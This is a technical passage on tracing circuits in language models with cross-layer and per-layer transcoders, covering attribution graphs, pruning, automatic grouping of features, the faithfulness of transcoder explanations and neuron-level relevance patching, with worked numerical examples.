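As before, a_s is the activation of the source, d_s^ℓ is the vector it writes at layer ℓ, and e_t is the encoder vector of the target. The sum runs over the layers where the source can write before the target reads. The matrix J_ℓ maps a vector from the source's token to the target's, adding up all the routes through the residual stream and the attention heads. A step along the residual stream leaves the vector unchanged, and a step through a head multiplies it by W_O W_V and by the frozen attention weight.

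As an example, let t be a feature F in layer 6. The weights below include the division by the normalisation denominator.

| Source | Activation | Weight into F | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surname feature in layer 3, same token | 2 | 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7 | 1.4 |
| "Professor" feature, earlier token | 2 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Token embeddings | – | – | 0.1 |
| Errors of earlier layers | – | – | −0.3 |

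The surname feature writes to the MLP outputs of layers 3, 4 and 5 before F reads, so its edge weight has three parts. The "Professor" feature reaches F only through an attention head, with an attention weight of 0.5. The four edge weights sum to 2.0, which is the input to F's JumpReLU. If F's threshold is 0.5, its activation is also 2.0.

This works because everything added to the residual stream before layer 6 comes from a token embedding, an attention head, a feature or an error. The heads only pass on, with fixed weights, what the other three have added. F's encoder takes a dot product with the total, and this equals the sum of its dot products with each contribution.

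The decomposition applies to F's input rather than its activation. *DifFRACT* (2026), which extends the method to diffusion models, gives two reasons: only the input is exactly additive, and the input remains informative when the feature is off. If the "Professor" edge were −0.8 instead, F's input would be 0.4 and its activation 0, but the edges would still show what kept F off.

Most of these values change on another prompt. If the head's attention weight falls to 0.1, the weight from "Professor" to F falls from 0.4 to 0.08. A different normalisation denominator rescales all the weights. The errors also change, and finding them requires running the original model on the new prompt. Only the direct part of the connection, the 0.7 from the surname feature, stays the same apart from normalisation.

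Exactness is also a poor measure of how much the graph explains. The error is defined as whatever the CLT missed, so the edges would add up exactly even if error nodes supplied nearly all of F's input.

### From millions of edges to a readable graph

Each token has around a hundred active features, so even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Computing them takes one backward pass per active feature. Most edges hardly affect the output, so the researchers prune the graph.

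They first take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, then A² contains the strengths of all two-step paths, A³ those of all three-step paths, and so on. The total influence of each node on each other node is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Suppose an output token receives an edge of 3 from feature F and an edge of 1 from feature H, while F receives an edge of 3 from feature G and an edge of −1 from H. The absolute values of the edges into each node are scaled to sum to 1. F then supplies 0.75 of the output's input and H supplies 0.25, while G supplies 0.75 of F's input and H supplies 0.25. F's influence on the output is therefore 0.75. G's influence is 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56, all through F. H's influence is 0.25 directly and 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.19 through F, or 0.44 in total. Because H's negative edge into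 F adds to its influence, pruning keeps important suppressing features as well as supporting ones.

The researchers rank the nodes by influence and keep the top ones that together account for 80% of the total influence. They then rank the remaining edges in a similar way and keep those that account for 98%. They chose both thresholds by hand. Pruning typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges, while the share of the behaviour that the graph explains falls by only 20%.

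Two scores measure this share. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back through features to the input tokens rather than to error nodes. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features or tokens rather than errors, with influential nodes weighted more heavily. It is unrelated to the completeness of a circuit under ablation, and here higher is better. Pruned nodes count as errors in both scores. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model continues with "telephone", a graph from a CLT with 10 million features had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Per-layer transcoders with the same total number of features had a completeness score of 0.78 and a replacement score of 0.37.

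The next table shows how the threshold affects the graph for "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG".

| Share of node influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

This example is small, but pruned graphs often still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, which is far too many for a person to take in at once.

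### How the model writes "DAG"

The main example in the paper is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model can't have memorised the answer. "DAG" is a single token because the tokeniser marks capital letters with a separate Caps Lock token.

To make the graph readable, the researchers group nodes with similar roles into "supernodes". For example, three features are active on the word "Digital", and each responds to the word in different spellings and contexts. Only the word's first letter, D, matters on this prompt, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes, so they form one supernode.

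The simplified graph has three main paths, starting at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Attention heads copy information from each word to the end of the prompt, where it activates features that promote the word's first letter in the correct position of the acronym, such as "say D_" and "say _A". These feed into features for "say DA_" and "say DAG", which raise the score of the output token. Each word also has a direct edge to the output, which runs through attention heads without passing through any other feature. Other features represent that the text is in an acronym and that the acronym already begins with N.

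The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by affecting which tokens the attention heads attend to, an effect the method doesn't trace.

### Testing the graph by perturbation

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so the mechanisms it shows are hypotheses about the original model. To test them, the researchers change the activations of some features, insert the result into the original model, and check whether later features and the output change as expected from the graph.

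Intervening on a CLT feature takes some care because the feature can write to the MLP outputs of several layers. Suppose it writes to layers 2 and 3. In the original model, part of what it writes at layer 3 may be a consequence of what happened at layer 2. Changing layer 2, letting the model react, and then changing layer 3 as well would count that part twice. The researchers instead use what they call constrained patching. They compute the changed MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance, hold them fixed, and let the model respond only after the last layer of the range. They also keep the attention patterns frozen.

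In the acronym example, supernodes were suppressed one at a time by multiplying their activations by −1. Suppressing the features for a word weakened the matching first-letter features. "Say DA_" became weaker when either "Digital" or "Analytics" was suppressed, as the graph predicts. Suppressing "say _A" barely changed the output until the factor was −5, perhaps because this supernode contains only one feature, while "say D_" contains six.

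The graph also predicts where a change should stop working. "Analytics" acts mostly through features in layer 13 and later, so these features can no longer pass on the change if the range of fixed MLP outputs extends into those layers. The effect on the output did shrink when the range extended that far.

These tests are less strict than they may appear. With attention frozen, a direct edge from one feature to another is almost certain to pass, because the experiment repeats the calculation behind the edge. Only the effects further down the path are real predictions. The researchers also usually chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect, and they often had to push features to negative multiples of their activation to change the output noticeably. They suspect their interventions capture the mechanisms incompletely.

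For a more systematic test, they ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and measured how much each later feature changed. The rank correlation between influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72. This is good evidence that the graph finds the pairs of features that matter, but influence has no sign, so the test doesn't show whether the edges correctly distinguish support from suppression.

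They also made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original model, then compared how the two responded. One layer later, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over the following layers, especially in the size of the response. So a graph's predictions are fairly reliable over a few layers but much less so over many. The short paths of a CLT can also leave out steps that the model takes.

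### Grouping the nodes automatically

Sorting the nodes into supernodes is the slowest part of the work. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) estimate that it takes one to two hours for a full graph. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features by their output vectors or their edges, but no automatic method produced all the groups they needed.

Patel and colleagues gave the task to GPT-5 mini. The model first describes each feature from five texts that activate it and from the tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the descriptions into named groups, and finally merges or removes some of the groups. A graph costs about 5 cents with 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents with 585.

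They tested this on 100 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", using graphs from per-layer transcoders for Gemma-2-2B. The pipeline found a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas, in 97 of the 100 cases. Switching these groups off made the correct answer less likely, and doubling their activations made it more likely.

They also compared the pipeline's groups with human ones on 15 graphs. Given a description of a group, a language model had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to it. It succeeded 67% of the time for human groups and 83% for automatic groups of comparable size. This test favours the pipeline, which forms its groups from the same kind of descriptions, whereas people may group features by their role in the graph. Both kinds of group scored 82% when the model had to recognise texts that activate a group. The pipeline does not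 use the graph's edges, layers or token positions. On arithmetic problems, its labels were too coarse to reveal the known structure.

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) group features by fixed rules instead. They measure how each feature responds to four or five variations of the prompt, such as "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas". A feature that always peaks on "Texas" goes into the group "Texas". A feature in a later layer that peaks on words like "is" just before "Austin" goes into "Say (Austin)".

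The table compares their groups for a CLT graph of the Dallas prompt with a published human grouping. The two scores here count only features that belong to a group.

| | Human | Automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Features in groups | 21 | 458 of 1,182 |
| Groups | 5 | 8 |
| Completeness score | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Replacement score | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Successful swaps to Austin | 38 of 49 | 40 of 49 |

Each swap started with a prompt about another state, suppressed that state's groups and amplified the groups from the Dallas graph. A swap succeeded if the model then answered "Austin". Swaps using random features from the same layers never succeeded, and swaps using the most influential features in the graph succeeded only 6 times. The automatic groups explain more than the human ones, mainly because they contain many more features, but both steer the model about equally well.

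Across all pairs of states, 73% of the swaps succeeded, compared with 0.7% for random features. On questions about painters, only 19% succeeded. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo searched for the best combination of groups and the best strength, and did the same for the random features. The swaps show that the groups contain the right features, but not that the edges between them are correct.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) take a third approach in *ADAG*, clustering nodes that respond to the same input tokens and affect the same outputs. They applied it to graphs of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. To score the cluster labels, they had a language model predict from a label alone how strongly each input token drives the cluster. The predictions correlated with the measured values at 0.77 on average for automatic labels and 0.78 for human ones. For effects on the output, the automatic labels did better,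 at 0.81 compared with 0.65. A person still has to choose the number of clusters.

### What the graph leaves out

Freezing the attention patterns can hide the most important step. In the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The attribution graph shows that the prediction comes from the earlier token "Sally", but not why the model attended to that token. Work on attention-only models had already used induction heads to explain this kind of copying in 2021. Ameisen and colleagues note that their method could count as a step backwards in this respect.

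The same happens when a model must choose the year World War II ended from three options. The graph traces the answer "B" mainly to a feature for tokens that follow "(B)", which is active on the correct option, but does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers found features that mark correct answers, and perturbing them affected the choice, but they had to find these features by hand. Attributing attention scores to pairs of features, as Ge and colleagues had done with per-layer transcoders, would help, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features.

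The graph also leaves out inactive features, even when their absence explains the output. In Haiku, features for "can't answer" are on by default, and features for well-known people suppress them. Explaining why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan therefore requires the "can't answer" features, which are inactive on that prompt. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about known and unknown people.

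Finally, error nodes sometimes dominate the graph. When a user asked Haiku, in scrambled spelling, to write malware, the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

### Reading the weights for all prompts at once

An attribution graph records what happened on one prompt. It can show how a model adds 36 and 59, but not directly how it adds two arbitrary numbers. For a more general description, Ameisen and colleagues turned to the part of each edge that doesn't depend on the prompt. They call it the virtual weight:

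V_st = e_t · Σ_{ℓ_s ≤ ℓ < ℓ_t} d_s^ℓ

This is the dot product from the previous section, with the source's output vectors summed over the layers in between. It ignores connections through attention heads.

The main difficulty is interference. Millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so their vectors overlap, and almost every pair has a nonzero virtual weight. If two features never occur in the same text, the weight between them has no effect on the model, however large it is. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the strongest connections had no clear relation to games. When the researchers examined the connections of 1,000 features over about 150 million tokens, they found that many of the positive weights, even among the largest one in a million, connected features that were never active together.

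One remedy is to take into account how often the features occur together. If i is the source and j the target, the researchers use

TWERA_ij = V_ij × E[a_i a_j] / E[a_j]

The fraction is the source's average activation, with each token weighted by the target's activation. (The name stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution.) If one pair of features has a virtual weight of 2 but the two are never active together, the pair scores 0. A pair with a virtual weight of 0.5 whose source averages 3 when the target is active scores 1.5.

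For the game feature, this ranking removed many unrelated connections. But some pairs with tiny virtual weights now ranked high only because they are often active together. The measure also fails for suppression. If one feature always prevents another from firing, the two are never active together, so their TWERA is 0 even though the connection matters.

The other remedy is to study only features that are active on a narrow task. This worked for adding numbers below 100. The researchers ran Haiku on all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" and kept the features active on at least 10 of them. They could plot each feature's activation for every pair of numbers, so they didn't have to guess its meaning from examples.

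For 36 + 59, the attribution graph has separate paths for the rough size of the sum and for its last digit. On the digit path, features for numbers ending in 6 and features for numbers ending in 9 together activate a "lookup table" feature for that pair of digits. This feature promotes sums ending in 5, which combines with the size estimate to produce 95.

The lookup features are necessary because a single feature can't detect a sum directly. Each number contributes separately to the feature's input, which therefore has the form f(a) + g(b). Suppose a feature with a threshold of zero fires for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Then f(1) + g(4) and f(2) + g(3) are both positive, and so is their total. But that total also equals (f(1) + g(3)) + (f(2) + g(4)), so at least one of these two terms must be positive. The feature therefore also fires for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. The model first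 has to detect particular combinations of numbers and then group those with the same sum.

The virtual weights show this structure for the whole task. For example, the lookup feature for 6 and 9 and the one for 7 and 8 both connect to features for numbers ending in 5, and most of the other connections also made sense. The perturbation results were mostly consistent with this structure. When the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9. Suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91 rather than the 92 one might expect from adding 6 and 6, so they warn against drawing strong conclusions from the exact numbers.

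In a joint 2025 report, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues cite evidence from other research for a different account of addition, in which transformers represent numbers on a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs of the same task don't seem to recover this structure. Transcoders are trained to reproduce outputs with few active features, which can break a smooth shape into many separate pieces. The lookup features may therefore reflect how the CLT solves the task more than how the model does.

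### Costs, tools and replications

Training is the most compute-intensive step. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end graphics processor. A CLT for the 9-billion-parameter version, with 5 million features and more training data, would take about 3,800 hours. They found CLTs at least as good as per-layer transcoders for the same amount of training compute, because a CLT needs fewer features in total.

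The activations also take a lot of storage. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released an open library that trains CLTs and produces attribution graphs. They used it to train a CLT with about a million features for Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100s. The activations for 300 million tokens would have taken about 20 terabytes, but they compressed them to about 4. They report replacement scores of about 0.8 for their CLTs.

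Once a CLT exists, computing a graph takes little compute. The open-source tool circuit-tracer, released in 2025, computes and prunes graphs, displays them in a browser and runs perturbations. PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page lists CLTs for Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and GPT-OSS 20B, and per-layer transcoders for Qwen 3 and for Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. By default, the tool limits each graph to 7,500 features. With the Qwen 3 transcoders, Hanna and Ameisen needed a few seconds per graph for the smallest model and a minute or two for the one with 14 billion parameters.

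Lindsey and colleagues report that several groups reproduced many of the original findings on small models. In Gemma 2 2B, one path runs from Dallas to Austin through features for Texas, and another runs directly from Dallas to Austin. The company Goodfire used CLTs to revisit the greater-than task in GPT-2. It found some features that apply only to a narrow range of start years and others that promote large numbers whatever the start year. One feature promotes even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with this task.

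In the replications on GPT-2, CLTs generally had higher replacement scores than per-layer transcoders with a similar number of parameters, but not dramatically higher. Skip transcoders reconstruct MLP outputs more accurately than plain ones, but their replacement scores were no better on GPT-2, although they had some advantage on Llama 3.2 1B. In another experiment, further training brought the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's but lowered the replacement score from 0.723 to 0.705, so a transcoder that imitates the model better can produce graphs that explain less of its behaviour.

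Researchers have since applied the procedure to models that process images as well as text. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses per-layer transcoders for a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters. Human experts still derive the final circuit from each graph.

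## Do cross-layer transcoders show the steps the model takes?

A cross-layer transcoder can predict every MLP output correctly and still compute them through different steps than the model does. This risk arises because a single feature can write to several layers, which also keeps the transcoder's graphs short. Such a feature may represent one concept that those layers build together, but it may also replace a real chain in which one layer computes something that the next layer uses.

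On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) may have removed both repetition and a step that matters. With per-layer transcoders, the graph contained a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT merged these into features at layer 1, which makes the graph much easier to read. However, the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which Copenhagen and Denmark features kept reinforcing each other. The CLT graph shows none of this. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the model really works this way, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful. In a pair of graphs they published for comparison, the average path from the input tokens to the output had a length of 2.3 with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Whether the CLT removed repetition or a step that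 matters can't be determined from these lengths.

### A two-step calculation with a one-step explanation

To find out whether a CLT would skip a real step, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a model whose steps they knew. It has two MLP layers, a residual stream and no attention, and they set its weights by hand so that it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is +1 or −1, and XOR is true if its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

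e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer has one neuron, which is active only if both XORs are true:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a = 1, b = −1, c = −1 and d = 1, then e = ReLU(1) = 1, f = ReLU(−3) = 0, g = 0 and h = 1. The second layer computes i = ReLU(2 − 1) = 1, so the answer is true. If we change d to −1, c and d are equal, so g and h are both 0 and i = ReLU(1 − 1) = 0. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so there is no superposition.

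Lange and colleagues trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly with about two active features per input, all of them in the first layer.

The CLT used eight features as a lookup table. Four of them correspond to the four inputs for which the answer is true. On the example input, one of these features fires and sets all five values, with its first decoder setting e, f, g and h and its second setting i. The other four features each detect a case in which one XOR is false. Their negative weights cancel what the first four would otherwise contribute to i.

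A simpler lookup table shows why one step is enough:

i = ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) + ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3) + ReLU(b − a + c − d − 3) + ReLU(b − a − c + d − 3)

Each term is 1 on one of the four true inputs and 0 on the other 15. So the formula always gives the right answer, but it never uses e, f, g or h.

The model and the CLT give different answers if we erase e on the example input before the second layer reads it. The model then computes i = ReLU(0 + 0 + 0 + 1 − 1) = 0, so its answer changes to false. The CLT still predicts 1 because it computes i directly from a, b, c and d. Lange and colleagues confirmed that the model fails when they cut the connection between its two layers.

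Per-layer transcoders trained on the same model also reconstructed it perfectly, but they kept both steps. The second transcoder read only e, f, g and h, although a, b, c and d were still available in its input.

### Why the loss rewards the shortcut

The CLT must activate features in the first layer to reconstruct e, f, g and h. To also produce i, it can either activate another feature in the second layer or give the already active features a second decoder.

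If the CLT uses TopK, the second decoder adds no sparsity penalty, because TopK limits only the number of active features. With the tanh penalty from the previous section, the second decoder increases the penalty slightly. That penalty uses the length of a feature's concatenated output vectors, so N vectors of length 1 count as √N rather than N, and the tanh flattens the increase further.

For example, suppose a feature has an activation of 1, each output vector has a length of 1, and the constant c in the penalty is 2. With one output vector, the feature's penalty is tanh(2) = 0.964. A second output vector raises it to tanh(2√2) = 0.993, an increase of 0.029. A separate feature in the second layer would instead add 0.964, about 33 times as much.

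Shallow networks usually need many more units than deep ones. If the task required ten XORs to be true instead of two, the model would need only 21 neurons, but a lookup table would need 1,024 features just to cover the true cases. However, the loss penalizes the features active on each input rather than the size of the dictionary, and a true input could still activate just one of the 1,024. Lange and colleagues concede that lookup tables may be infeasible when there are many more than 16 possible inputs. A CLT with millions of features presumably has room for shortcuts on common patterns, but not for every combination of concepts in ordinary text.

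### Signs of the shortcut in language models

If CLTs for language models take such shortcuts, a disproportionate share of their active features should be in the early layers. Lange and colleagues tested this by training a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders for GPT-2 small on 100 million tokens, with 10,000 features per layer. CLTs have to be trained jointly, so they trained the per-layer transcoders jointly too, to keep the comparison fair. In the CLT, the L0 of layer 0 was often more than three times that of later layers. In the per-layer transcoders, L0 was similar across layers, so the imbalance doesn't simply reflect GPT-2's activations.

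For Gemma 2 2B, they used transcoders that others had trained, and built attribution graphs for several dozen prompts, including memorised texts, handwritten sentences and text from the internet. They calculated what share of the positive attribution came from the features up to each layer. With per-layer transcoders, this share grew roughly in proportion to depth. With the cross-layer transcoder, nearly all the positive attribution came from layers 0 and 1.

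This evidence is indirect, since nobody knows the true circuits of GPT-2 or Gemma. The shortcut would explain both results, but so might a harmless process. If a concept appears in layer 1 and later layers only maintain or amplify it, a CLT is supposed to represent it with a single early feature, and crediting that feature would be correct. CLTs also capture some intermediate steps, such as the "say DA_" features in the acronym example.

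### Two accounts of a software licence

The choice of transcoder can also change what a researcher concludes about a particular behaviour. The MIT licence, which is common in open-source software, contains the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" here with nearly 100% probability, and Lange and colleagues wanted to know whether the model had simply memorised the text.

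The graph built with per-layer transcoders has two groups of late features that together lead to "sell". One group promotes forms of the word, including "sold" and "sale". The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs, and it receives input from the verbs in the list and from features for software and legal text. Words of the licence also connect directly to the "sell" features, which may reflect memorisation. The graph thus suggests that the model applies general grammar to the licence and adds a small memorised correction.

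The CLT graph also has features that promote "sell" and one that fires at the commas in this particular list. But these connect mainly to features in layers 0 and 1 that identify single tokens or fire almost everywhere. Lange and colleagues could not find a counterpart to the features for lists of verbs. A researcher using this graph would conclude that the model had memorised the whole phrase.

To check whether the verb-list features were just an artefact, they generated 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs. The features fired where expected on 11 of them and on none of 20 control prompts. Steering the features with a factor of −0.7 made the model continue the MIT licence with "selling" instead of "sell". On an invented licence, the same intervention shifted its predictions towards words such as "publishing" and "licensing".

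These experiments are good evidence that the model uses something like the verb-list features. They don't show that the incentive to take shortcuts caused the CLT to miss them. A reader argued in an online discussion that the case study might show only that one CLT lacked one feature. Lange replied that missing middle-layer features was exactly the problem, because the loss encourages it, and that the team was working on further cases. Lange and colleagues also accept that the CLT could be right and that the intermediate step could be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders.

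Lange mentions another unexplained finding, that CLTs fail on memorised sequences. If CLTs tend to become lookup tables, one would expect these sequences to be the easiest for them.

### Does the route matter if the answers agree?

Another reader argued that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it makes wrong predictions about inputs unlike those in the training data. The reader suggested running the toy CLT on inputs other than +1 and −1 to see whether its output differed from the model's.

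The simpler lookup table above shows how such a test could work. With a = 1.5, b = −1.5 and c = d = 1, the model computes e = 2 and therefore i = 1, even though c and d are equal. In the lookup table, all four terms are 0. The two methods agree on all 16 training inputs but not on this one.

Lange found the suggestion interesting, but argued that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions on new inputs. One model could multiply by repeated addition and another by the method taught in school. They would give the same answer for every pair of numbers, but an explanation of how one works would be wrong about the other. The reader accepted this definition, but still cared about unfaithfulness only where it led to wrong predictions.

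The disagreement becomes smaller if the predictions include the effects of interventions, because erasing an intermediate result would affect repeated addition and the school method differently. Someone could use either explanation to forecast a model's answers, but would need the one that matches the model to disable one step or to check whether the model really carries out the intermediate steps of a calculation.

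Good reconstruction does not reliably show that a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) takes the same steps as the model. Ameisen and colleagues note that a CLT with no reconstruction error on its training data could still have learned a fundamentally different function from the model's. In their perturbation tests, larger CLTs were worse than smaller ones at predicting the size of the original model's response, and slightly worse at predicting its direction.

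### Per-layer transcoders can be unfaithful too

Olah (2025), in the preliminary note *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, had already shown that a transcoder for a single layer can learn the wrong mechanism. The layer he studied computes the absolute value of each input as ReLU(x_j) + ReLU(−x_j).

Most inputs are sparse random vectors, and on these a transcoder learns almost exactly the right features, one for each ReLU. Olah then made one vector, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), recur in 5% of the training data. The transcoder now learned an extra feature that detects p as a whole and writes p to the output:

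p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

The original layer does not treat p specially, but the sparsity penalty favours memorising it because that takes one active feature instead of the three the correct solution needs. The features for the first three inputs changed so that they no longer fired on p. Olah found that such memorisation depends on the product of the vector's frequency and the strength of the sparsity penalty.

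Suppose λ = 1 and b = 2, and only the memorising feature is active. On p, its activation is 3 − 2 = 1, so the transcoder correctly outputs (1, 1, 1). If the first input falls to 0.9, the layer outputs (0.9, 1, 1). The memorising feature's activation also falls to 0.9, so the transcoder outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). Each input affects all three of the transcoder's outputs but only one of the layer's.

This error shows up in the Jacobian, and Olah therefore added a term to the loss that penalises the difference between the two Jacobians:

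‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

Calculating the full Jacobian matrices would take a lot of compute, so in practice one compares their effects on random vectors. In the toy model, matching the Jacobians removed the memorising feature, although some remaining features were still slightly wrong. A transcoder could match the Jacobian artificially by learning features that have large weights but are barely active, since these change the Jacobian but add little to the sparsity penalty. An exact match may not be desirable, because superposition adds small, irrelevant terms to the model's own Jacobian.

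*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that, in per-layer transcoders of real language models, features that don't correspond to single neurons agree poorly with the Jacobian and differ between training runs. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests the methods on a model with known features. In that test, a transcoder's output vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with the true ones, compared with 0.47 for an SAE. So training on the MLP's function seems to help, but does not guarantee the right features.

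Olah points out that a per-layer transcoder has to predict the model's state after a single nonlinearity, which limits how far its mechanism can diverge from the model's. It can misrepresent what happens within a layer, but the next layer's transcoder starts from the model's actual state. CLTs lack this safeguard because they can predict a later layer's output from features computed many layers earlier.

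### Remedies and what they measure

Lange and colleagues thought the most promising short-term remedy was to penalize the sum of the lengths of a feature's output vectors, rather than the length of those vectors joined into one. The penalty for a feature with N decoders would then grow roughly as N rather than √N. They had not tested this, but Hansen had tried it while training CLTs for Qwen 3 and saw little change in how L0 was distributed across layers. The change also made the penalty harder to tune, because the lengths of the output vectors varied more.

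The tanh may explain why the effect was so small. In the numerical example above, adding the decoders' lengths would raise the penalty on a feature with two decoders from tanh(2√2) = 0.993 to tanh(4) = 0.999. A second decoder would still add far less to the penalty than a new feature would. Adding the lengths makes the penalty proportional to the number of decoders only where the tanh is close to a straight line.

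A second option is to restrict how far a feature can write, for example to five layers. This would prevent the longest shortcuts and greatly reduce the compute needed for training. A model with 80 layers would need about 400 sets of decoders instead of 3,240. But a feature could still skip steps within its five layers, and the CLT could no longer use a single feature to represent a concept that does persist through the whole model. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues had already listed limited ranges as an open question, mainly because they would save compute.

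Lange and colleagues also suggest penalising large differences in L0 between layers, or rewarding features that track the activity of the model's neurons at each layer. The penalty could make the CLT learn spurious features for layers that do little.

In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (November 2026) take the opposite approach and let the CLT distribute its active features freely across layers. For each token, they rank the features from all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base together and keep the 360 with the largest outputs. They compare this with a CLT that keeps ten features in every layer and with one that uses JumpReLU.

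| CLT | Active features per token, all layers | Variance unexplained | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| TopK within each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Cross-Layer TopK did best on all three measures. On average, it used 12 to 14 active features in most of layers 10 to 22, because these layers are hard to reconstruct, and only 0.9 in the last layer. It used 13.8 in the third layer, more than that layer's low reconstruction error would suggest. Zhuo and colleagues consider this consistent with Lange's argument that early features can write to later layers with little added penalty.

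These measures don't test whether the CLT takes the same steps as the model. The replacement and completeness scores penalise only error nodes, so a shortcut made of features doesn't lower them. The CLT for the XOR model has no reconstruction error, so it would get perfect scores on all three measures even though it misses the entire second step. Equalising L0 across layers would not test this either, since the extra features in later layers need not correspond to steps in the model. A more direct test, which exposed the XOR shortcut, is to interrupt what one layer passes to the next in the original model and check whether the CLT predicts the result.

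## Can circuits be traced through the model's own neurons?

Transcoders are separate networks, so they can take different steps from the model. A circuit made of the model's own neurons requires no trained substitute and no error nodes. The usual objection is that neuron circuits are far too large. Marks and colleagues, for instance, needed many times more neurons than SAE features to account for subject-verb agreement. Arora and colleagues argue that this gap came from researchers' choices about which numbers to count as neurons and how to score them.

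### Measuring before the output projection

Marks and colleagues had counted the coordinates of an MLP's output as neurons, but the output projection mixes the real neurons together to produce those coordinates. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, each MLP has 14,336 neurons but only 4,096 output coordinates. A single neuron can affect all of these coordinates, so a circuit made of them might need thousands of nodes to describe what one neuron did.

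Output coordinates also lack the special status that the nonlinearity gives to neurons. Arora and colleagues think this is why their circuits became about 100 times smaller when they measured before the output projection instead of after it, using integrated gradients for scoring in both cases. The neurons' scores also had more outliers, so a few top neurons covered more of the total effect.

These circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. Replacing integrated gradients with relevance patching (RelP) closed the rest of the gap.

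### How RelP scores a neuron

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, introduced the method under this name, and Arora and colleagues developed it at the same time. The score of a node v has the same form as in attribution patching:

RelP(v) = (v(x) − v(x′)) × ∂m/∂v

Here x is the original prompt, x′ is its partner and m is the measure of the behaviour. The difference lies in the gradient. The model runs normally on x, but the backward pass treats some of its values as constants:

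| Operation | Formula | Change in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | x_i / √(ε + mean of x²) | The denominator is constant |
| SiLU | z × sigmoid(z) | sigmoid(z) is constant |
| Attention | Σ_k A_k v_k | The attention weights A_k are constant |
| Product in a gated MLP | g × p | The gradient is halved |

The last row is called the half rule. Like the other rules, it conserves attribution, meaning that the contributions of all the inputs to an operation add up to its output. For a linear function without a constant term, multiplying each input by its gradient does this. But once a gated neuron's sigmoid is a constant s, its activation is s × g × p, where both readings g and p are linear in x, so doubling x quadruples the activation. For any function that scales this way, the inputs times their gradients add up to twice the output, so the half rule halves the gradient. Without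 it, the attribution along a path through three gated MLPs would be eight times too large.

As an example, take the gated neuron from earlier with a gate reading of 3 and another reading of −2. Suppose feature A adds 1 to both readings, while feature B adds 2 to the gate and −3 to the other reading. Since sigmoid(3) is 0.953, the activation is 0.953 × 3 × (−2) = −5.72. The contributions are

A: ½ × 0.953 × (1 × (−2) + 1 × 3) = 0.48

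B: ½ × 0.953 × (2 × (−2) + (−3) × 3) = −6.19

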